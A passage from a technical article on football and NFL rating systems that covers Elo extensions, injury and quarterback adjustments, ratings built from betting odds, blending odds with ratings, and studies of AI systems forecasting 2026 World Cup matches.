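| Standard Glicko-2 | 0.9985 | | 0.2060 |
| Winning margin | 0.9989 | −0.0005 | 0.2060 |
| One home advantage for all teams | 0.9985 | 0.0000 | 0.2060 |
| Recent form | 0.9983 | 0.0002 | 0.2060 |
| Home advantage that varies by team | 0.9982 | 0.0003 | 0.2059 |
| Adjustments after transfer windows and between seasons | 0.9980 | 0.0005 | 0.2059 |
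| "FIFA prior" | 0.9977 | 0.0007 | 0.2058 |
| Dominance in match statistics | 0.9971 | 0.0014 | 0.2056 |
| Best combination | 0.9928 | 0.0057 | 0.2041 |
| Market | 0.9795 | 0.0189 | 0.1996 |

Dominance weighting was the most useful single extension. It enlarges the rating update when the winner also dominated the match statistics and shrinks it when the winner was outplayed, but never below a tenth of its normal size. Using the winning margin made the log loss slightly worse.

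The best combination closed about 30% of the gap to the market, with a log loss of 0.993 against the market's 0.980. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, the remaining gap is a little over two standard errors. The gains from single extensions are so small that their ranking could easily change in other seasons.

The paper emphasises its Brier scores, which look better for the model. They improve from 0.165 to 0.159, compared with 0.154 for the market, which would mean the model closed 61% of the gap to the market. But these figures do not fit the three-way formula printed in the paper, under which good football forecasts usually score between 0.5 and 0.6. They look more like squared errors in the expected score. This would explain why adding home advantage improved them by 2.6% but had no effect on log loss, since the draw model already allowed for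 home advantage. Log loss and the ranked probability score are safer to quote.

The choice of score could also have led a forecaster to pick the wrong model. A "stacked" model, which combined several forecasts without market data, improved the Brier score by 3.7%, but its log loss on wins, draws and losses was 1.036, the worst of all the versions tested.

### Resets between seasons

Before each season, FiveThirtyEight moves every NFL team's rating a third of the way towards the average. If the average is 1,500, a team that finished on 1,800 starts the next season on 1,700. This makes sense if good teams usually get worse and bad teams usually improve over the summer, but it makes the ratings less accurate for teams whose strength doesn't change. A team correctly rated at 1,650 would drop to 1,600 and then need many games to recover.

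The right fraction to reset depends on the league and the period. Silver Bulletin found that NFL teams carried over more of their strength between seasons before the salary cap began in 1994. A forecaster can estimate the fraction by comparing early-season results with the ratings from the end of the previous season. If a rating point predicts only two thirds as much early in the season as it does later, a one-third reset is about right.

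A reset towards the average treats a club that kept all its players the same as one that sold half of them. Silver Bulletin's model instead gives equal weight to the team's rating at the end of last season and a rating of its new squad. The squad rating adds up a projected value for every player, based on the last three seasons, age and, for younger players, draft position. This requires much more data, but it can lower a team's rating in September because of a player who left in July. Paine (2025) blends ratings from the previous three seasons with odds.

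### How much of the gap does player news close?

The NFL is a good place to test the use of player news because quarterbacks matter so much. Silver Bulletin estimates that they account for about 30% of the value players add, and that changing the quarterback can be worth seven points or more in extreme cases. At FiveThirtyEight's rate of 25 Elo points per point on the scoreboard, that is at least 175 Elo points. Losing even one of the best players at another position usually makes a team only half a point to one point worse, or about 12 to 25 Elo points.

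*Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?* compares betting odds with three NFL models: FiveThirtyEight's plain Elo, its version with a quarterback adjustment, and ESPN's Football Power Index. ESPN's model rates attack, defence and special teams separately and uses betting odds in its preseason ratings. In each of the four seasons when all three models were available, 2019 to 2022, the quarterback version had a better Brier score than plain Elo. If the two were equally good, this would happen by luck one time in sixteen. ESPN's model had the best score of the three in 2019 and 2021, but the worst in 2022.

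The odds were still more accurate overall than any of the models. The quarterback version picked at least as many winners as the odds in its first two seasons, but not in the next two. A bettor who backed a team whenever a model gave it a better chance than the odds implied would have lost 3.7% with plain Elo, 6.7% with the quarterback version and 2.5% with ESPN's index. These returns cover different years, so they don't show that the quarterback adjustment made Elo worse.

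Quarterback news therefore closed only part of the gap. It matters a lot in a few games, but most are unaffected. Suppose that in one game out of ten, a team is missing a quarterback worth 100 Elo points and its rating doesn't reflect this. In an even game, the forecast is then wrong by 14 percentage points. On the study's two-way Brier scale, where a 50% forecast always scores 0.25, this error adds 0.14², or 0.02, to the score. Averaged over all games, it adds only 0.002, which is small compared with the variation in plain Elo's score from season to season, between 0.207 and 0.235.

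In a single game, though, news such as a player's return can account for the whole disagreement between Elo and the bookmakers. Before the first game of the 2014 season, Elo favoured Seattle over Green Bay by 10 points, while bookmakers favoured Seattle by 6, a difference equivalent to 100 Elo points. Green Bay's quarterback, Aaron Rodgers, was back from injury, but the team's rating still included results from games he had missed.

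Injury news is often uncertain. According to Silver Bulletin, NFL players listed as "questionable" play about 70% of the time, and those listed as "doubtful" about 7%. If a questionable quarterback is worth 100 rating points, it is reasonable to lower the team's rating by 30 until the team confirms who is starting.

### Line-ups and squad values in football

*Predicting match outcomes in association football using team ratings and player ratings* (Arntzen and Hvattum, 2021) compares Elo team ratings with the average plus-minus rating of the players in each starting line-up. The type of plus-minus rating it uses is based on how a player's team does while that player is on the pitch. Forecasts from the two were about equally good, and using both was significantly better than using either alone.

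A team rating that averages the ratings of the starting players can reflect a transfer or injury before the first result that follows it. But replacing one of the eleven starters changes the average by only an eleventh of the difference between the two players' ratings. Plus-minus ratings are also based on past matches, so they lag when a player improves or declines. And the forecaster has to predict the line-up or wait for the team to announce it, usually shortly before kick-off.

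Squad values are easier to collect. *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* compares forecasts on 600 test matches from the 2023/24 and 2024/25 seasons. The log loss was 0.932 for Elo, 0.928 for Transfermarkt squad values and 0.923 for an equal mix of the two forecasts. Forecasting from past frequencies of wins, draws and losses gave a log loss of 1.029, so adding squad values increased Elo's improvement over this baseline by about 9%. Elo did better than squad values in the first test season and worse in the second.

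This was a hard test of whether squad values add new information, because the study used each club's value from the previous season, which misses the latest summer transfers. It also kept the Elo ratings fixed from 1 September, so they could not respond to results during the season. Current squad values and weekly Elo updates might both do better.

Differences in Elo and in the logarithm of squad value are strongly correlated, at 0.88. In the model that used both, a squad worth twice the opponent's was equivalent to roughly 48 extra Elo points. By that estimate, a club whose squad loses a fifth of its value, with no change at its rivals, would lose about 15 points. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate comes from comparing different clubs rather than following one club through a sale. Transfermarkt also tends to underestimate transfer fees, by amounts that vary between players,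 and its coverage is worse for weaker clubs.

### Chasing noise

Every extension adds settings, which makes it more important to choose them using only earlier matches. Suppose a useless change typically moves the average log loss by 0.0015 in either direction. The best of twenty such changes will then appear to gain almost 0.003, about twice what dominance weighting gained in the Premier League.

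Testing a correction for a rare event, such as an injury, requires an especially long record. An adjustment that corrects a 100-point error improves the log loss by about 0.04 in each match it affects, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The expected gain reaches two standard errors after about 200 affected matches, and matches in which the adjustment is zero don't help. Most forecasters will have to take the size of an injury adjustment from odds or published research instead of estimating it themselves.

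Adding a bonus for recent form to a rating usually helps little. A team that has won its last four matches has already gained rating points for them, so the bonus counts the same wins again. That is only justified if the rating was moving too slowly. In the Premier League test, the bonus improved the log loss by 0.0002.

### Counting the same news twice

The same problem arises with injuries, but more slowly. Suppose a team rated 1,700 loses a player worth 100 points. The forecaster correctly subtracts 100 points from every forecast but updates the rating as usual. As the results come in, the rating itself starts to drop:

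| Matches since the injury | Average rating, K = 20 | Correct adjustment | Error if the adjustment stays at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | −100 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,686 | −86 | 14 points too low |
| 10 | 1,675 | −75 | 25 points too low |
| 24 | 1,650 | −50 | 50 points too low |

After 24 matches, the forecaster is counting half of the injury twice.

Silver Bulletin adjusts a team's rating by comparing the expected quarterback with the average quality of the quarterbacks who played in the team's recent games. After Tom Brady left the New England Patriots, a replacement who was better than most quarterbacks would still have produced a negative adjustment, because the team's rating reflected games with Brady. The adjustment shrinks as the replacement plays more games. The average has to cover about the same period as the rating. If it covered only ten games and K was 20, the adjustment would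 disappear after ten games, when the rating would still be 75 points too high.

Another solution is to include the adjustment in the expected score when updating the rating. Against an opponent rated 1,700, the weakened team's expected score is 36% instead of 50%, so it loses 7 points for a defeat instead of 10, and gains 13 for a win. If the missing player is worth 100 points, the rating stays at about 1,700 on average, and the forecaster can remove the adjustment when the player returns. If he is worth only 50, the team will do better than expected without him and its rating will slowly rise, so it will be too high when he comes back.

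## Building ratings from odds and blending the two sources

Forecasters can also bring news into a rating by using the odds on a team's matches. They then don't have to estimate the effect of each injury or transfer, because bettors have already done so.

### Putting odds into the Elo update

Wunderlich and Memmert replaced the result in the Elo formula with the expected score implied by the odds before the match:

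R_new = R_old + K(M − E)

M is the market's probability of a win plus half its probability of a draw, after proportional normalisation. E is the expected score from the ratings, as before. The calculation does not use the match result.

In the running example, M is 66.7% and E is 61.3%. With a K of 175, the home team gains about 9 points and the away team loses the same number, so the rating difference rises from 80 to about 99. One set of odds closes almost half of the 40-point gap between the ratings and the market. If the home team then lost 3–0, its rating would stay the same until bookmakers set odds for its next match.

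They tested the method on nearly 15,000 matches from the top English, German, Spanish and Italian divisions and the two main European club competitions. The ratings had two seasons to settle, the next three seasons served to fit an ordered logit, and the last five, with about 7,500 matches, were the test. They measured log loss in bits, which the last column converts to natural logarithms:

| Forecast | Best setting | Log loss, bits | Log loss, natural |
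|---|---|---|---|
| Betting odds | | 1.3795 | 0.9562 |
| Odds-based Elo | K = 175 | 1.3913 | 0.9644 |
| Elo with goals | K = 4 × (1 + goal difference)^1.6 | 1.4008 | 0.9710 |
| Elo with results | K = 14 | 1.4032 | 0.9726 |

Each forecast was significantly better than the one below it. Using goals closed a tenth of the gap between results-based Elo and the odds, and using past odds closed half of it. The odds before a match are therefore better evidence of a team's strength than the result. The best settings seem to have been chosen on the same matches used for the test, which makes all three Elo versions look slightly better than they are. But odds-based Elo still beat the goals version significantly with a K as low as 30 or as high as 400.

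The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the odds' advantage comes from news about the match itself, a question the older English test left open. Odds-based Elo reflects what bettors thought of each team in earlier matches, but not injuries, line-ups or motivation in the current one. It improves on results-based Elo by 0.0082, and the current odds improve on it by another 0.0082. About half of the advantage therefore seems to come from judging the teams' general strength better, and half from information about the particular match. The half attributed to match information also includes the effect of each team's latest result and any error in converting a rating difference to probabilities.

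### Why the best K was 175 for odds and 14 for results

By the half-life calculation, a K of 175 closes half of a rating gap in two to three matches, while a K of 14 takes about 34. Ratings built from odds can use the larger K because odds are less noisy than results. A football result scores 0, 0.5 or 1, so it typically misses the expected score by about 43 percentage points, mostly because of luck on the day, which doesn't affect odds set before the match.

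The trade-off between noise and lag shows how much cleaner the odds are. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in whatever goes into the update, and q is the typical change in a team's strength between matches, the best K is roughly:

K = q/σ

For results without draws, σ is 0.5, which gives the earlier rule of K = 2q. For football results, σ is about 0.43, so a best K of 14 implies that strengths change by about 6 points between matches. With the same q, the best K is 175 if σ is about 0.034. One match's odds are then like a measurement of the team's expected score with an error of three or four percentage points. This figure is rough, because any K from 100 to 300 did almost as well and the formula is less accurate when K is large.

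Slow adjustment is therefore the right response to noisy results. A results-based rating with a K of 175 would have a typical error of more than 100 points from luck alone. To make a rating both fast and steady, a forecaster has to use better information.

A large K doesn't make the odds-based rating volatile, because M and E are usually close. In February 2015, Borussia Dortmund were bottom of the German league. Their results-based rating had dropped by almost 100 points, but their odds-based rating had hardly moved. They recovered that spring and finished second and third in the next two seasons. When Leicester City unexpectedly won the Premier League in 2015/16, their results-based rating rose by about 130 points and their odds-based rating by about 60. Leicester finished 12th the following season. Wunderlich and Memmert picked these cases because they were striking, so the cases illustrate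 the method but don't prove that it works.

The odds-based rating adjusts much faster when a team's strength has really changed. Suppose a team loses a player worth 100 points and the odds reflect this correctly. Five matches later, its odds-based rating is about 23 points too high, while a results-based rating with a K of 14 is still 90 points too high.

### Recovering strengths from tournament odds

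Odds on the winner of a tournament also reflect teams' strength, but a team's chance of winning depends on its opponents too. In the earlier knock-out example, the team rated 1,800 played the one rated 1,600 in its semi-final and had a 46% chance of winning the tournament. If it had drawn the 1,750 team instead, its chance would have been 39%.

Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik's solution was "inverse" simulation, the method behind their bookmaker forecast for EURO 2008. It works like this:

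1. Remove the overround from each bookmaker's odds and average the log-odds across bookmakers to get each team's chance of winning the tournament.
2. Give every team a starting strength.
3. Simulate the tournament many times with the real draw.
4. Raise the strength of teams that won too rarely and lower the strength of those that won too often.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the simulated chances match the bookmakers'.

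In the four-team example, the chances are 46%, 28%, 18% and 8%. If all four start with equal ratings, each wins 25% of the simulations, so the first two ratings go up and the other two go down. The process ends with gaps of 50, 50 and 100 points between neighbouring teams, as in the original ratings. Only the gaps matter, so the average rating can be any number.

Groll, Hvattum and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024*, used odds from 28 bookmakers and 100,000 simulations per round of adjustment. Their strengths predict goals:

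expected goals = e^(0.15 + own strength − opponent's strength)

For the previous EURO, France had an odds-based strength of 0.334 and Hungary −0.202. For their match, the formula gives France 1.99 expected goals and Hungary 0.68. The match ended 1–1. *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) instead used the simpler Bradley-Terry model, whose strengths convert directly to Elo points.

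The first step is the weak point. The median overround on the tournament winner was 16.8% for EURO 2024, 17.3% for EURO 2020 and, according to *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the FIFA Women's World Cup 2019* (2019), 24.8% for that tournament. All three papers assume that each bookmaker took the same margin on every team. Because of the favourite-longshot bias, this probably overrates the weak teams, and using the power method there should reduce the error.

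Groll and colleagues put the odds-based strengths into a model with 20 other predictors and trained it on the 195 matches of the five EUROs from 2004 to 2020. The odds-based strength and the squad's market value were the most important predictors, followed by a rating based on past results and one based on individual players. This ranking doesn't show how much each adds, since all four largely measure the same thing.

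### When an odds-based rating is useful

If a match already has good odds, they are a better basis for a forecast than a rating built from odds. The rating is useful for matches that don't have odds yet, such as next month's fixtures or a quarter-final that may never happen. In the running example, the home team's updated rating is 19 points higher than its opponent's before home advantage. In the return fixture, the opponent would get the 80 points of home advantage and lead by about 61, which gives it an expected score of 58.7%.

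Odds-based ratings also allow comparisons across a whole league. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, estimated weekly team strengths from the odds on about 55,000 games in the four main North American leagues. Basketball had the widest spread of strengths and the largest home advantage, while ice hockey and baseball games were much closer to coin tosses. They treated the odds as true probabilities after finding no significant misfit, but the average implied chance of a home win was above the actual frequency in every league, by 0.7 percentage points in baseball and 2.6 in the NFL. Some of this gap may be overround left in the averages. Any other part of it would make home advantage look too large, so the estimate is worth checking against results.

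Goto and colleagues suggest that organisers could use odds-based Elo for fairer rankings and tournament structures. It might produce better seedings, but few teams would accept winning a match and losing ranking points because bettors had expected them to struggle. For the European club competitions, *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* concludes that seeding by ordinary Elo should be close to optimal anyway.

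### Blending odds with a rating

If a match has both odds and a rating, the forecaster can take a weighted average of the two. The first step is to put them on the same scale. Rating points work well, and so do log-odds, which are rating points divided by 174. With a weight w on the market:

D = w × D_market + (1 − w) × D_rating

The odds in the running example imply a rating difference of 120 and the ratings give 80. With an assumed weight of 0.8 on the market, the blend is:

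0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 112

The blended expected score is 65.6%, compared with 66.7% from the odds and 61.3% from the ratings. If the draw probability stays at the market's 26.1%, the forecast is 52.5% for a home win and 21.4% for an away win.

The best weight depends on the size of the errors in each source. If a is the typical error of the market's rating difference, b is the typical error of the rating's, and the errors are independent, then:

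w = b² / (a² + b²)

A weight of 0.8 is right if the rating's error is twice the market's, for instance 80 points against 40. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since bettors look at the same results that go into the rating, and often at the rating itself. With a correlation ρ between the errors, the formula becomes:

w = (b² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

If the market's error is 40 points and the rating's is 80, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the best weight on the market to 1, and the rating adds nothing. Blending in a rating improves on the odds only if the rating's errors are small enough or weakly enough correlated with the market's.

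### Testing whether the rating adds anything

These errors can't be observed directly, so the weight has to come from past matches. In a sport without draws, the forecaster fits a logistic regression with both sources as inputs:

ln(P(win) / P(loss)) = c + m × market log-odds + r × rating log-odds

The market's weight is m/(m + r). If m + r is more than 1, the probabilities from the two sources were too close to even, and the blend should be more extreme than their average. The constant c corrects for errors in home advantage. For football, an ordered logit with the same two inputs works.

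The rating adds information to the odds if r is clearly different from 0, a test similar to the one Reade and colleagues used on exact scores. A rating can predict results well on its own and still fail this test. The forecaster should then compare the log loss of the blend with that of the odds alone on later matches not used in the fitting.

Estimating the blending weight takes a lot of data. Suppose the two sources typically differ by 60 rating points, which would produce a gap in log loss about as large as the one between odds and results-based Elo in Wunderlich and Memmert's test. In fairly even matches, the standard error of the fitted weight is then about 5.8/√n, where n is the number of matches. After a Premier League season of 380 matches it is 0.30, so one season is too little data to distinguish a weight of 0.8 on the market from a weight of 1, or even from 0.5. Reducing the standard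 error to 0.1 takes about 3,400 matches.

The exact weight matters little. If the right weight on the market is 0.8, using it lowers the log loss by about 0.0006 per match compared with the market alone, and by about 0.01 compared with the rating alone. A forecaster without thousands of past matches can just choose a high weight for a good market.

### What studies of blending have found

Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers'odds in modelling football scores*, blended expected goals instead of rating points. One estimate came from each team's record in attack and defence. The other came from the odds of seven bookmakers, by working out which scoring rates would produce the implied probabilities. They fitted the model to nine seasons in the top English, German, Italian and Spanish divisions and tested it on the tenth, 2016/17. The table shows the average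 probability each forecast gave to the actual result:

| League | Blend | Odds, Shin's method | Odds, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 40.1% | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| England | 43.5% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Spain | 45.5% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Italy | 44.3% | 45.5% | 45.1% |

The blend was slightly worse than Shin's method in all four leagues. This is weak evidence against blending, because the measure used, the average probability assigned to the actual result, is not a proper score and rewards forecasts that give the favourite a higher probability. That alone could explain why Shin's method beat proportional normalisation in every league.

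Egidi and colleagues also report that history and odds seemed to contribute about equally. But their model has a separate weight for each team in each match, and a single score gives almost no information about that weight. An estimate near one half may mostly reflect the neutral assumption they started from. The high betting returns in the paper also look like expected profits calculated with the model's own probabilities. Such profits always appear when a model disagrees with the odds, so these returns don't show that the blend was better.

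Other results are mixed. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Manner in which a blend of a statistical model and betting odds only occasionally beat the odds alone. *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) describes a logistic regression that uses both bookmakers' point spreads and a set of team efficiency ratings. The model won a forecasting contest on the US college basketball tournament, though luck can matter a lot over fewer than 70 games.

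The clearest example of a weaker source adding information comes from outside sport. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that searches the news and estimates probabilities for questions on prediction markets. Its developers fitted weights for the system and the market price that add up to 1, and scored each question with weights fitted to the others. The Brier scores use the two-way scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0.25:

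| Questions | AI alone | Market alone | Blend | Weight on market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.67 |
| Market questions from ForecastBench, a public test | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.14 |

On the heavily traded markets, the AI system did worse than the price, but its fitted weight in the blend was still a third, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. On the other set, the blend with a fitted weight did slightly worse than the AI system alone. All these questions were about past events, so a search could accidentally turn up the answer. The developers estimated that this affected about 1.65% of search results, and two checks changed the score on ForecastBench by less than 0.001.

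Equal weights are a good choice when neither source is clearly better. In *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, weights fitted to past seasons predicted goal differences slightly better than the equal mix of Elo and squad value, but no combination was best on every measure and in every season.

### AI forecasters at the 2026 World Cup

An AI system with web search can informally blend ratings, injury reports and odds by reading them before it answers. Ding and colleagues asked four such systems for probabilities about 24 hours before each of the 104 matches at the 2026 World Cup. The systems were Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. Each system also placed virtual bets of up to $100.

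Their probabilities for a win by the first-named team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, and all four picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. None beat the market's overall Brier score, but the margins were tiny:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Bets against the favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.469 | 0.807 | | |
| Claude | 0.471 | 0.806 | about 42 | −24% |
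| Grok | 0.471 | 0.803 | 5 | +33% |
| ChatGPT | 0.473 | 0.814 | about 20 | −14% |
| Gemini | 0.483 | 0.820 | about 14 | −12% |

Claude and Grok matched or very slightly beat the market on log loss. The paper states that the market had the best Brier score in both the group stage and the knock-out rounds, but its figures contradict this. Gemini beat the market by 0.001 in the group stage, and the other three models beat it by 0.002 to 0.006 in the knock-out rounds. All of these differences are too small to mean much.

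According to the paper's abstract, betting against the market lost money for all four systems, but the table shows losses for only three and a 33% profit for Grok. Grok placed only five such bets, so its profit is no evidence of skill. The other three systems' losses are not strong evidence about skill either, because favourites at this tournament won more often than their odds implied. A flat $100 bet on every favourite would have made a 10% profit.

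"Against the market" here also means only that the system backed a result other than the most likely one. A forecaster who gives the away team in the running example a 22% chance agrees that the home team is the favourite, but would still expect a 4.5% profit from betting on the away team at odds of 4.75.

The odds in this study were mostly one bookmaker's opening lines, so the systems may have found later and better odds when they searched. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) used closing odds. The best of its seven models, with web search and two hours before kick-off, had a Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the closing odds. Choosing the best of seven models after the results are known slightly overstates how well the models perform.

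The market scored 0.469 in one study and 0.498 in the other, although both covered the same tournament. That difference is larger than any gap between the market and an AI system in Ding and colleagues' table. The two studies may have used different odds or settled some knock-out matches differently, so it is safer to compare forecasters only within the same study.

Schröder and colleagues also asked the same models for forecasts without web search. For forecasts made a day before kick-off, search improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512. With search, the models' explanations mentioned odds or markets 60 percentage points more often, recent form 68 points more often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. The improvement may therefore come partly from reading the odds, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the other information. How often a model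 mentions the odds also isn't a reliable measure of how much it uses them. In Ding and colleagues' study, Claude mentioned the market in every forecast and Gemini in only 12%, yet both models' forecasts stayed close to the market's.

Averaging several AI forecasts helps little when they agree so closely. The average forecast of Schröder and colleagues' seven models was only 0.005 better than that of a typical model. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDCUP ARENA*, found much the same with six models that could search the web. On average, the models picked the right result in 63.9% of matches, compared with 64.4% for always backing the bookmaker's favourite, and they sided with that favourite in 86% to 90% of matches.

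In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, three small models discussed each World Cup group and each knock-out match and agreed on a forecast, without seeing betting odds or using search. Their training data ended at least ten months before the tournament, yet their accuracy was not significantly different from Polymarket's. However, there were only 44 events and the favourite won 35 of them, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

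The main risk is counting the odds twice. If an AI forecast is effectively 90% market price, averaging it equally with the market gives a forecast that is 95% market price. Like a rating, an AI forecast should be blended with the odds only if testing shows that it adds information they lack.

### Which source to start from

| Situation | Start from | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid market | Closing odds, or the latest available | Give a rating 20% of the weight at most, unless past matches support more |
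| Thin market | Midpoint of the best prices | Give the rating more weight as the gap between prices widens |
| No market for this match | Odds-based ratings, if earlier matches had odds | Adjust for news since those matches |
| No odds at all | Elo with a well-fitted K | Average it with squad value or another separate source |
| Distant event | Current team strengths and a simulation | Compare with the odds on the winner |

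The error formula gives a reasonable weight for a thin market. Suppose the best bid is 40 cents and the best offer is 60 cents. The midpoint could be off by up to ten percentage points, or about 70 rating points, which adds a typical error of about 40 points. If the market's error would otherwise be 40 points and the rating's error is 80, the best weight on the market drops from 0.8 to about two thirds. This again assumes independent errors, so two thirds is probably a little low.

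For a distant event such as next summer's tournament, the forecaster can estimate strengths from recent match odds, simulate the tournament with strengths that vary from run to run, and compare the results with the winner odds adjusted by the power method. If the two methods differ on a favourite by more than a few percentage points, the most likely causes are the draw, an injury expected to heal in time, or too little uncertainty in the simulation.
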